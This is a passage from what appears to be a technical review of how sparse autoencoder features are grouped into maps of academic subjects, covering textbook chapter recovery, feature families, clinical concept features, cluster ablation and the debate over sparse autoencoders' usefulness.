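| Cells | 12% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Textbook definitions | 15% | 14% | 4% |
| Sediment | 0.3% | 5% | 70% |

The "alveoli" feature scores well on enrichment and localisation, and "cells" scores well on support and enrichment. "Textbook definitions" scores well only on support. "Sediment" is a geology feature, but it might make the shortlist through localisation if the biology book mentions sediment mainly in a passage on fossils.

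The biology run used support as a minimum requirement. The researchers dropped features with a support rate below 0.0005 or a total activation below 10, and also the 20% of features in each layer with the least support. They ranked the rest mainly by enrichment and localisation and kept the top 30,000. If the ranking pooled both layers, that is nearly a quarter of all the features, so the shortlist is loose and most of the narrowing has to happen in the second stage.

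That stage assembles an evidence packet for each feature, with its label, biology sentences that activate it, sentences from the other books, the chapters in which it is active with their titles, and some chapters for comparison. Software then removes features that have no label or whose label describes only a surface form, such as a spelling. An automated judge, presumably a language model, answers three questions about each remaining feature:

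1. Is the concept in the label visible in the biology sentences?
2. Does it belong to the biology, or is it incidental background?
3. Does it fit the biology text better than the text used for comparison?

The judge must cite the sentences that support its first answer and give a one-sentence reason for the others. "Sediment" would probably pass the first question and fail the second.

This is better than reading labels alone, though seeing the label first can bias the judge. Removing features with surface-form labels is even riskier, because a genetics feature labelled "words containing 'gen'" would be discarded before anything examined its sentences. Winnicki and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy or how many features passed, so we can't tell from the study what share of the dictionaries is about biology.

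### Recovering the chapters of a textbook

The surviving features become the points of a co-occurrence graph. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set from that feature's activations across the book. It counts as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence there. The researchers computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of features at all four levels and kept only each feature's strongest links.

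In a picture of the sentence-level graph, the chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, hormones and breathing each activate features in a different region. The four subchapters on the respiratory system overlap within one region, but the activity for each one peaks at a different spot. The researchers also measured how well the graph follows the book:

| Unit of text | Alignment with chapters | Alignment with subchapters | Link weight within chapters | Distance ratio |
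|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.005 | 0.849 | 87.0% | 0.828 |
| Paragraph | 2.190 | 0.836 | 81.1% | 0.781 |
| Subchapter | 1.109 | 0.226 | 57.5% | 0.849 |
| Chapter | 0.995 | 0.247 | 23.0% | 0.983 |

The link weight column is the easiest to read. In the sentence-level graph, 87% of the total similarity is on links between features with the same dominant chapter.

The alignment scores are a scaled form of the mutual information between the graph's clusters and the textbook's divisions. Unlike adjusted mutual information, they have no maximum of 1, so a score of 2.005 is possible. The study omits the scaling formula, so readers can't convert the scores to a familiar scale, but they can still compare rows. Alignment with chapters is about twice as high for sentences and paragraphs as for whole chapters.

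The distance ratio is the average distance between features from the same chapter divided by the average distance between features from different chapters. A value of 1 would mean no separation. At sentence level, features from the same chapter are about 17% closer together on average, which is much less separation than there appears to be in the picture.

The results get worse for longer units because a single sentence is enough to make a feature count as present in a whole chapter. Suppose the "alveoli" feature is present in 40 sentences of the respiratory chapter and in one sentence each of the chapters on circulation and animal diversity. The "insulin" feature is present in 30 sentences of the hormone chapter and in one sentence each of the same two chapters. If the two features never share a sentence, their sentence-level similarity is 0. At chapter level, they share two of the four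 chapters in which either is present, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The fall from 87% to 23% is therefore mostly due to the choice of unit and is weak evidence about the model.

### How much of this comes from the filter

Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the filter used chapter boundaries and localisation statistics. They argue that recovering the chapters is still a real test, because the chapters share vocabulary and neither the layout nor the clustering used chapter labels as a target.

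However, the filter could produce much of the result by itself. Suppose every surviving feature is present in 100 sentences, 90 of them in one chapter. Two features with different main chapters can share at most 20 sentences, 10 in each of the two chapters, so their Jaccard similarity can't exceed

$$\frac{20}{100 + 100 - 20} \approx 0.11$$

Two features with the same main chapter can have a similarity of up to 1. A graph of such features is likely to have most of its weight within chapters, whatever the model has learned about biology. The 90% figure is invented, and if the real features are less concentrated, the filter explains less of this pattern.

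The table has no chance baseline that would settle this. Random links would be too weak a baseline, because if the book had 20 chapters with equal numbers of features, only about 5% of random links would be within a chapter, far below 87%. A stricter null model would shuffle each feature's active sentences within their chapters, like the earlier shuffle within document types. If about 87% of the link weight were still within chapters after the shuffle, localisation would be enough to explain the figure. A graph of the textbook's words would be another useful comparison.

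The subchapter results might hold up better under such a test, but the ranking also used localisation by subchapter. The cleanest check would be to filter the features with one biology textbook and build the graph from another with a different chapter structure. The study covers one book and one pair of layers, so for now it demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about how the model organises biology.

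*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* builds graphs of Gemma Scope features on general web text and on WMDP-bio, a dataset about hazardous biology, and compares them with a null model. Its method, nodewise LASSO, predicts each feature's activity from the other features under a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. It links two features only if one helps predict the other after accounting for the rest. For example, if "alveoli" and "insulin" occur together only because both occur with "human anatomy", the graph should not link them.

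The resulting graphs had few links, and many of them joined features with related meanings. The graphs were stable when the data were resampled, and they divided into modules. Some of the structure appeared in both datasets and some in only one. Neither decoder cosine nor plain correlation explained the graphs well. These results make it more plausible that real structure exists within a field, but they don't test whether that structure follows the field's own divisions.

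### A tree built from labels, and the "yellow" feature

Winnicki and colleagues also organised the biology features into a tree, with single features as leaves and broader concepts above them. The tree uses the features' labels instead of their co-occurrence. The algorithm embeds the labels, reduces the number of dimensions, and links two features only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. This removes many links to vague labels such as "biological processes", which may be among the nearest neighbours of hundreds of labels but can have only a few nearest neighbours itself.

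The algorithm then splits the features from the top down. It picks starting features that are far apart, assigns the others to the nearest one, and tries again if a group is too scattered or too weakly linked. To name a group, it collects typical members, extreme members, and features just outside the boundary. Those outside features help keep the name from becoming too broad.

The tree makes a large set of features easier to browse, but the textbook comparison doesn't test it, since all the scores in the table are for the co-occurrence graphs. Any errors in the labels also carry over into the tree. In an example from Winnicki and colleagues, a feature labelled "yellow" had a strong link to one for national parks, and the sentences in which both were present were mostly about Yellowstone. A tree built from labels would put this feature among the colours, perhaps close to pigments, while the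 co-occurrence graph puts it near parks.

They found the error while writing a short description of each link. Their software collects sentences in which both features are present and sentences in which only one is. It checks that the first set supports both labels, then proposes a phrase for the relation and uses the other sentences to rule out wrong readings. The comparison showed that the link was about a place name. The same comparison could be an easy way to check labels in any subject map. When two features with unrelated labels have a strong link, someone should read the sentences in which both are present.

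### Links from one layer to the next

The co-occurrence graph is symmetric, so it can't show whether one concept leads to another. To study this, Winnicki and colleagues used a transcoder, a sparse network that reads the residual stream at one point and predicts what the model will add to it. Their transcoder had about 16,000 units and covered the step from layer 20 to layer 21. Each unit $k$ reads with a vector $\mathbf{r}_k$ and writes a vector $\mathbf{w}_k$.

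The researchers placed the layer 20 dictionary on the reading side and the layer 21 dictionary on the writing side. The evidence for a link from feature $a$ in layer 20 to feature $b$ in layer 21 is

$$\sum_{\text{tokens}} \sum_k (\mathbf{d}_a \cdot \mathbf{r}_k)^+ \; t_k \; (\mathbf{e}_b \cdot \mathbf{w}_k)^+$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_a$ is the decoder direction of feature $a$, $\mathbf{e}_b$ is the encoder vector of feature $b$, and $t_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ on the token. The plus sign means that negative values become zero. The sum covers only tokens on which both features are active.

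Suppose "oxygen" in layer 20 and "gas exchange" in layer 21 are both active on one token. For one transcoder unit, the match with "oxygen" is 0.5, the activation is 4 and the match with "gas exchange" is 0.3. Multiplying these gives 0.6. A second unit contributes 0.1, for a total of 0.7. If any of a unit's three numbers is zero, that unit adds nothing.

The software makes the graph for a sentence readable by merging features in the same branch of the label tree, unless a link runs between them. The result is a small diagram of groups with arrows.

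These arrows are weaker evidence of causal links than they look. Replacing negative values with zero leaves out every case in which one feature suppresses another. The residual stream also carries information forward unchanged, so "gas exchange" may be active in layer 21 simply because layer 20 had already represented it. Winnicki and colleagues describe the arrows as explanations and don't claim to have found the model's unique causal structure. They plan to add the effects of attention. Removing "oxygen" and measuring the change in "gas exchange" would test the link between them more directly.

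### Feature families in astronomy and computer science

An older study mapped two fields without using a textbook. In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues grouped features for research abstracts into the small families described earlier, with separate dictionaries for astronomy and for machine learning. They found the families in these steps:

1. For each pair of features, count the abstracts on which both are active and divide by the number on which one of them is active. Ignore results below 0.1.
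2. Keep the strongest set of links that connects the features without forming a loop.
3. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one.
4. Start from each feature that no arrow points to and follow the arrows. Everything reached this way is one family, with the starting feature as its parent.
5. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all. Merge away duplicates, meaning families that share more than 60% of their combined members.

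Since step 2 forbids loops, a feature that belongs under two parents can lose one of its links. Repeating the process may place such features in another family.

In a typical family, a broad parent feature is active alongside each of its child features, but the children are seldom active together. For example, an astronomy family called "Machine Learning" includes features for transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. An abstract usually discusses only one of these methods.

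This pattern was much clearer in astronomy than in machine learning. In the three main astronomy dictionaries, a child was typically active with its parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with another child. In the machine-learning dictionaries, the ratio was at most 3.5, and it was 1.2 in the largest one. At 1.2, the features still form a group, but there is little reason to call one of them the parent.

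Some groups had no shared meaning, and O'Neill and colleagues describe their low-scoring families as mostly spurious. They found a similar problem when they matched features across dictionaries of different sizes. One set of matches made sense. Every dictionary had a feature for periodic signals, and the largest added one for near-periodic changes in blazars, which are galaxies with a jet pointed at the Earth. In another set, a feature for luminous blue variables, a type of star, matched features for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe and for Lyman-break galaxies. These subjects have little in common except their similar abbreviations (LBV, LTB and LBG).

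The map of a field also contains features that don't belong to any of its branches. One astronomy feature with a nearly perfect label score was active on papers that criticise or refute a theory, including a paper that ruled out a kind of black hole as an explanation for dark matter. Other features were active on humorous writing.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for similar groups in the decoder weights and found none, so a map of these dictionaries based only on directions would probably not have shown the families. Li and colleagues found a relation between co-occurrence and direction in Gemma, but for much broader groups and in a different kind of model.

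### What the two fields share

Astronomers use machine learning, and 330 papers appeared in both the astronomy and machine-learning collections, so the two dictionaries should have some features in common. O'Neill and colleagues looked for the machine-learning feature closest to each astronomy feature. Most astronomy features had no good match, and matches were rarer in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features per abstract.

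The astronomy family for machine learning did somewhat better. Its eight features had an average cosine similarity of 0.59 with their best matches. To test whether the matched features meant the same thing, the researchers gave each astronomy feature the label of its match and measured how well the borrowed label predicted its activity. On average, the correlation fell by only 0.07. However, the closest pair by direction did worst:

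| Astronomy feature | Best match in machine learning | Cosine similarity | Change in correlation with the borrowed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and machine learning | Automation in computational processes | 0.90 | −0.47 |
| Regression analysis | Regression techniques and applications | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| Artificial neural networks | Artificial neural networks | 0.64 | 0 |
| Gaussian processes | Gaussian processes in machine learning | 0.59 | +0.03 |
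| Deep learning | Convolutional networks and applications | 0.39 | −0.17 |

Ten pairs elsewhere in the dictionaries had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but little overlap in meaning. In one, the astronomy label was "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and the machine-learning label was "Subgraphs and their representations". The researchers note that several of these pairs share wording.

The labels may be partly responsible. The labeller for each dictionary saw abstracts from only one field and was instructed to identify concepts highly specific to that field. A general feature for smaller structures within larger ones could therefore get a label about galaxies in one dictionary and about graphs in the other. The activations of the ten pairs had an average similarity of 0.91, which supports this reading. If it is right, the pairs are general features that a map of either field would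 wrongly present as specific to that field.

The low number of shared features is also hard to interpret because two dictionaries trained on the same data can differ in more than half of their features. Some of the mismatch would probably have appeared even if both had been trained on astronomy. Training one dictionary on both collections and counting the features active in each would avoid this problem.

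All these features come from an embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, so each one describes an entire abstract. Researchers can't examine the features at individual tokens or layers, and the model doesn't use its embedding of the abstract to predict the next word. The families show how an embedding model arranges research topics, which is useful for finding papers, but not whether a language model would have the same features or use them when answering a question about astronomy.

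O'Neill and colleagues suggested comparing their features with the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus, an expert-compiled list of the field's concepts. That would replace machine-written labels with an outside standard.

### Newer maps of single sciences

Medicine has such a standard, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use to record diagnoses. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used 17 of its chapters, such as circulatory and respiratory diseases, as the branches of their map. They took 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a main diagnosis a trained coder assigned. They averaged a model's activations over each summary, passed the average through a sparse autoencoder, and looked for the single feature that best identified each chapter. They chose the features on half of the patients and tested them on the other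 half.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random summary from the chapter activates the feature more strongly than a random summary from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. At the best layer, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.92 for five Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 for six Gemma models. A classifier that used all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of the eleven models, so a single feature often did nearly as well.

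The scores were almost the same from the earliest layers onwards. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a circuit that the model reuses throughout, but it would also happen if certain words were enough to identify the chapter. To test for this, they took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other text. About two or three of the ten were active in the Qwen models on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction". Fewer than one was active on average on summaries from a neighbouring chapter, and almost none were active on sentences about sport or food.

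The neighbouring chapters are a good control because they rule out features for clinical writing in general. The bare diagnoses are less convincing, because a full summary of a heart attack also contains drug names and test results, and features for those words would be inactive on the diagnosis alone. A classifier trained only on the words of the summaries would show how much of the score those words can explain.

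The study also defines a direction for each chapter by decoding the difference between the average sparse codes of summaries inside and outside the chapter. A newly trained dictionary for a medical model gave directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.835 to the original ones. This agreement mostly follows from good reconstruction, so it does little to solve the problem of unstable features. Decoding the difference between two average codes gives the difference between two average reconstructions, and any two accurate dictionaries will roughly agree on that, even if their individual features differ.

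This method starts from the ICD's branches and finds features for them, so it can't discover a division that the ICD lacks. But researchers can test whether the directions affect diagnosis by adding them to a model's activations. In the Qwen models, this produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases.

Other recent maps cover models that don't read ordinary text. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from the activity of genes in single cells. For each feature, it takes the 20 genes with the strongest average activation and uses databases to check whether any biological processes or pathways are overrepresented among them. If 5 of the 20 belonged to a pathway with 200 of 20,000 genes, that would be 25 times the 0.2 expected by chance. It then links features that are active together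 more often than in shuffled data and divides the resulting network into modules. This comparison gives the map a chance baseline, which the biology textbook study lacks. It finds that the features reflect known biology much better than they reflect how genes regulate each other.

In chemistry, researchers have mapped models trained on SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters (ethanol is CCO). *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) arranges features by how many molecules activate them, how strongly, and how consistently. The features range from rare ones for particular chemical groups to common ones that are active on very different molecules and may have several meanings. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) sorts features by the kind of character, atom or substructure they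 respond to. The atoms and substructures are easier to check for than most concepts in an ordinary chemistry textbook, because the paper defines them as exact search patterns that a program can look for in each molecule.

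## What a subject map shows about the model's knowledge and what it does not

People usually want to use a subject map to draw conclusions about the model, such as that it knows a lot of chemistry or links physics to engineering. But even a map that has passed the checks for membership, chance and retraining describes the autoencoder's dictionary of features rather than the model itself. Each of these conclusions therefore needs a further assumption, and most of those assumptions can be tested.

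### Large clusters and the amount of knowledge

A large cluster is some evidence that the model knows a lot about the subject. A concept that the training text mentions often is more likely to have its own feature, and the model probably knows more about it. The model should therefore tend to have more features for subjects with a lot of training text, and to know more about them.

Some features in a dictionary divide up information that fewer features could cover. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by stitching, which means moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for the same layer. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. If adding a feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, the feature carries information that dictionary lacked,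 and they call the feature novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classed a feature as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 novel features compared with the 768-feature one, and adding them all reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%. The other 879 features, 57% of the larger dictionary, mostly divided the same information differently. The method also worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with a threshold of 0.4. Leask and colleagues didn't count novel features by subject, but anyone who sees a chemistry cluster double in size could use stitching to find out how much of the growth is new chemistry.

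Subjects that involve many quantities may also have large clusters because of how the model represents continuous concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, years and colours, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lay along a curved shape with few dimensions, called a manifold. Those for days of the week formed a loop. Moving the activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

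Three features could cover a curve that lies in a three-dimensional part of the activation space if their directions span that part and they are active in different proportions at different points on the curve. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture and prove that an idealised sparse encoder achieves it under strict conditions. For a shape that occupies $k$ dimensions, one condition is that the cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, which is 0.2 for three dimensions. Real dictionaries often contain pairs of directions that are more similar than this. The alternative is tiling, in which each feature covers its own stretch of the curve.

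Dictionaries of five designs were trained on 500 million tokens, and those that explained more than 85% of the variance were analysed. For each concept, features were added one at a time, starting with the one that explained the most variance and then adding whichever explained the most of what remained. The total variance explained levelled off only after many more features had been added than the concept's shape had dimensions. The dictionaries had spread each concept over many partly redundant features. For the concept of calendar years, most dictionaries had some features that were active only for years ending in a particular digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

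A thermodynamics cluster could contain thirty features for different temperature ranges even if the model has only one concept of temperature. A direct way to test whether a subject's share of features tracks the model's knowledge of it would be to take several models with dictionaries of the same design, width and training text, and check whether those with a larger share of chemistry features also do better on chemistry exams. Comparing subjects within one model is less informative because some exams are harder than others.

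### Missing clusters and ignorance

The London boroughs example shows that a model can contain knowledge that no feature in its dictionary represents. Muhamed and colleagues note that Anthropic's dictionaries had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for coffee shops or street intersections.

Leask and colleagues give an example of a feature that a smaller dictionary misses. Their 1,536-feature dictionary has a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in their 768-feature dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's average reconstruction error was 2.70 when this feature was inactive and 3.29 when it was active, while the larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so a map of the smaller one would omit something that the model represents.

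Reconstruction error can therefore help to explain why a subject is missing from a map, especially alongside questions that test the model directly:

| Model answers questions on the subject | Reconstruction of the subject's text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Much worse than for general text | The dictionary lacks the features |
| Yes | About as good | Broader features cover the subject, or its features are in other clusters |
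| No | Much worse | Unclear, because the activations may contain information that neither the dictionary nor the questions reveal |
| No | About as good | The model probably lacks the knowledge |

Training a classifier on the raw activations can help with the unclear case. If the classifier can identify correct statements about the subject, including on topics it wasn't trained on, the model represents some of the knowledge even though it answers badly. In all four cases, the model's answers to questions are better evidence of ignorance than the map.

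### Neighbouring subjects and reasoning

A model does not necessarily use physics and engineering together just because they are next to each other on a map. Maps based on decoder directions give the strongest evidence that it does, because features with similar directions often promote similar words. But features can promote similar words without contributing to the same chain of reasoning. The model can also combine features from subjects that a map would separate, as it did with sport and geography in the example about Kobe Bryant.

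Features that jointly represent a single concept may not even be close together. When a group of features captures a shape, their directions can be nearly at right angles. When they tile it, they may never be active at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping such features, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. Decoder cosine and plain correlation didn't recover the three groups. The clearest results came from conditional co-activation, which is the probability that one feature is active given that another is, and from the Ising model, which comes from physics:

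$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. $h_i$ accounts for how often the feature is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct connection between two features after allowing for all the others. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" features are almost never active together, $J_{ij}$ is strongly negative. In this method, that counts in favor of grouping them, because features that cover different parts of the same shape aren't active together.

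Nine features are too few to establish which measure is best. But when Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a whole dictionary, they also found a group of features they hadn't been looking for, which encoded the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific contexts. Physicists, chemists and biologists all use this concept, so a map with one subject per feature would have to put the group under one field or split it up.

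Researchers could test whether a model uses two subjects together by writing questions that need both, such as questions about magnetic resonance imaging that need physics and anatomy. If switching off the physics cluster reduces accuracy on these questions much more than on equally difficult questions about anatomy alone, the model relies on physics features for them. Repeating this for many pairs of subjects would show whether the model tends to use subjects together when they are close on the map.

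### University subjects and the model's own divisions

Some evidence suggests that models organise knowledge in roughly the way people do. Immunology features formed recognisable branches, and a few features were enough to identify each chapter of a medical classification. However, many studies start with a list of subjects that people already use, or have a language model name the groups, so the resulting groups are likely to look familiar.

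Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested how well features form a hierarchy from general to specific without starting from such a list. They trained six types of autoencoder, with about 6,144 features each, on three models' internal representations of images. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was active during at least 90% of the specific feature's activity, weighted by activation strength. They checked whether the specific features were more specific, whether those under the same general feature resembled each other, and whether linked features' activations rose and fell together.

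In an ordinary TopK dictionary for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, about 2,120 features fell into a hierarchy, but only about 80 of them were at the third level or deeper. One Matryoshka design had 3,341 features in a hierarchy, including 1,147 at those levels, but the distinctions there were often slight. A design that forced features into a fixed hierarchy during training worked badly. It had 361 groups, each with 16 specific features under a general one, and the specific features usually had no clear connection to the general one.

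The activations were inconsistent even where the grouping made sense. Grandien and colleagues describe "soft absorption", in which a general feature weakens as a specific one strengthens, although both are active. If the same happens in text, a "physics" feature might be weakest in the passages most clearly about quantum mechanics. A minimum threshold for recording activations would then leave it out of the record for those passages.

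Some branches followed language instead of subject matter. CLIP's features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards were all under "pool", which the researchers attribute to the shared word in its captions. All the dictionaries came from image data, so the study can't establish how a language model relates physics to chemistry. The study does show that a hierarchy can be coherent without matching an academic one. Representing a university's faculties, departments and specialisms would also require more levels than most of these dictionaries had.

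A fair test of whether the model organizes its knowledge by academic subject would group the features without a list of subjects, then compare the clusters with several human classifications, including university departments, types of document and shared vocabulary. The claim has some support if departments match the clusters better than the other classifications do, and better than departments match a map made from words alone.

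### Features as the model's own units

A map seems most informative if its features are the units the model computes with. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical and set three requirements for them. The set must be unique, so that another analysis would find the same units. It must also be complete, and each unit must be indivisible.

Sparse autoencoders have trouble with all three. Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The evidence on uniqueness is mixed. Leask and colleagues found that two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size shared 94% of their features, counting a feature as shared if any feature in the other dictionary had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with it. Paulo and Belrose found only 42% in Pythia, but they used a stricter matching rule. Most of a dictionary can be reproducible, at least under looser matching.

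To find out whether features can be divided further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. The second autoencoder learned 2,304 features of its own, called meta-features, and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction.

| Original feature | Meta-features used to rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science, fame, astronomy, German, electricity, an initial capital E |
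| Rugby | Sport, leagues, Ireland, an initial R |
| Android | Operating systems, phones, cities in California |

The meta-features resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries of similar size. This fits the idea, illustrated earlier by "red circle", that wide dictionaries combine simpler properties. The Einstein feature also shows the problem with assigning one subject to a feature, because its parts include physics, language, fame and spelling.

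To check the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of the meta-features and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so a broad hint such as "sport" could often be enough. The meta-features explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that every feature is indivisible, but not to show that the meta-features are the true units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

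Bhalla and colleagues argue, much as Gerasimov and colleagues did for planes, that different training runs can divide the same curve into different pieces. The shape may therefore be reproducible even when its pieces aren't. If so, a group of features that reappears across seeds, widths and designs would be a better candidate for a unit. Removing the group should also change the model's behaviour in a way its description predicts.

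### Switching off a cluster

The most direct test of whether the model uses a cluster is to switch off the cluster's features. If the model uses a "chemistry" cluster for chemistry, switching it off should lower the model's performance in chemistry more than in other subjects, and more than switching off other equally active features would.

Hoang and colleagues used a version of this test for copying and rule-following tasks. They encoded the model's activations, set the selected features to zero and decoded the result. They then added back the part of the original activations that the dictionary couldn't reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the outcome. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of features of the same size that were active about as often and as strongly.

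In all 12 combinations of four tasks and three dictionary designs, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. On the label task, accuracy was still 76.5% without 25 features from a ReLU dictionary, compared with 18.4% without the nine TopK features. Both results came from the same model, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the dictionary splits the model's activations into features.

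For a subject map, the procedure could be:

1. Choose new text and questions for the cluster's subject and for several others.
2. Draw at least 20 random sets of features outside the cluster, as active on the subject's text as the cluster is.
3. Switch off the cluster and each random set in turn, keeping the unreconstructed part of the activations.
4. Measure how much the average next-token loss rises, and how much accuracy on the questions falls.
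5. Compare the damage in the subject with the damage elsewhere, after subtracting the average for the random sets.

Suppose a chemistry cluster and a cluster for textbook style each have 150 features and are equally active on chemistry text, so the same random sets serve as a control for both. The invented figures below give the rise in loss per token:

| Features switched off | Chemistry | Physics | History |
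|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry cluster | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Textbook-style cluster | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Random sets, on average | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, a rise of 0.42 multiplies the typical probability of the correct next token by about 0.66. After subtracting the random sets, the chemistry cluster's effect is 0.32 on chemistry, 0.03 on physics and −0.06 on history. The difference between its effect on chemistry and its average effect on the other two subjects is

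$$0.32 - \frac{0.03 + (-0.06)}{2} = 0.335$$

For the textbook-style cluster, the same calculation gives 0.005. Switching it off raises the loss more than switching off random sets of features does, but the increase is almost the same in every subject. If switching off some of the random sets raises the loss on physics by 0.11 or more, the chemistry cluster's effect on physics could easily be chance.

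Step 2 matches the features on the subject's text because a chemistry feature and a weather feature might be equally common in general text, but only the chemistry feature would be active on most chemistry passages. Removing it would change more of the activations on those passages, which could raise the loss even if the feature had no special role.

A high score can also come from vocabulary alone. Without its chemistry features, the model may predict fewer technical words but still reason correctly about a reaction described in everyday language. Questions in everyday language can distinguish a loss of vocabulary from a loss of reasoning ability. A low score is hard to interpret because other features may supply the same information, and the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct may also contain information about chemistry.

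SAEBench's Targeted Probe Perturbation test also removes features selected for one class and compares the damage to that class and to others. It measures the damage with classifiers trained on the activations, so it can't show whether the model's own answers depend on the features. Scores for Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries generally fell as the dictionaries got wider, though not at every step. Chanin's doubts about this benchmark also apply to that trend.

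### Removing a subject's knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models, using biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Setting biology features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to set them to negative values, which the features never take in normal use. Changing a single feature this way could make the model fail some of the questions with few side effects outside biology.

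Changing many features at once removed knowledge of more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights.

These results make the test in the previous section harder to interpret. A model may still answer biology questions correctly after its biology features are set to zero, so a null result doesn't mean that a cluster is unrelated to the subject. Setting the features to negative values has a stronger effect, but it pushes the activations outside their normal range, and some wrong answers could come from general disruption. To measure that disruption, the same negative values need to be applied to the random sets of features.

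### The dispute over usefulness

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether features help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple linear classifiers trained on the raw activations did very well, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. Classifiers limited to a few features did worse on those new kinds of prompt. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority afterwards, although Google released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

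Attempts to steer models with features also had mixed results. According to Hoang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods often outperformed features, while Arad and colleagues (2025) found that success depends on the type of feature. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, and others have a recognisable effect on the output. This suggests some failures came from choosing features by the text that activates them, as most subject maps do.

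Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) responded to pessimism about sparse autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone who already knows which concept to detect can collect examples and train a classifier on the full activations, so a dictionary adds little. A dictionary can still reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which a classifier cannot do because it has to be trained to detect a chosen concept.

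This distinction explains much of the evidence. Detecting harmful intent and removing biology knowledge start from a known concept, and on these tasks features did poorly compared with simpler methods or had large side effects. The group of features for measurement error is a small example of discovery. Bhalla and colleagues also cite work that used sparse autoencoders to debug deployed models and to find possible biomarkers in a model of epigenetics, the chemical changes that affect how genes work. A discovery still needs confirmation by another method, since a dictionary can produce convincing features even from a random model.

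By 2026, the criticism had moved on to what features are. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries scored about as well as trained ones, and Hoang and colleagues found that few features push the output in one consistent direction. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many earlier failures came from treating each feature as a separate concept. They say changing a single feature can push activations off the curve the model uses, which would make steering unreliable. They didn't repeat the failed experiments with groups of features, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. They also regard grouping features after training as a workaround until researchers develop methods for finding whole shapes directly.

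### Which uses a rough map can support

A rough map is good enough for finding features to study. A researcher interested in electrochemistry can open the nearest cluster, read the texts that activate its features and discard the features that don't fit, so a wrong label wastes only a few minutes. A map can also help the researcher choose what to inspect next, such as an unexpected group of medical features in a dictionary for a coding model. In both cases, the researcher checks the features before drawing a conclusion, so the map only needs to work better than searching at random or by keyword.

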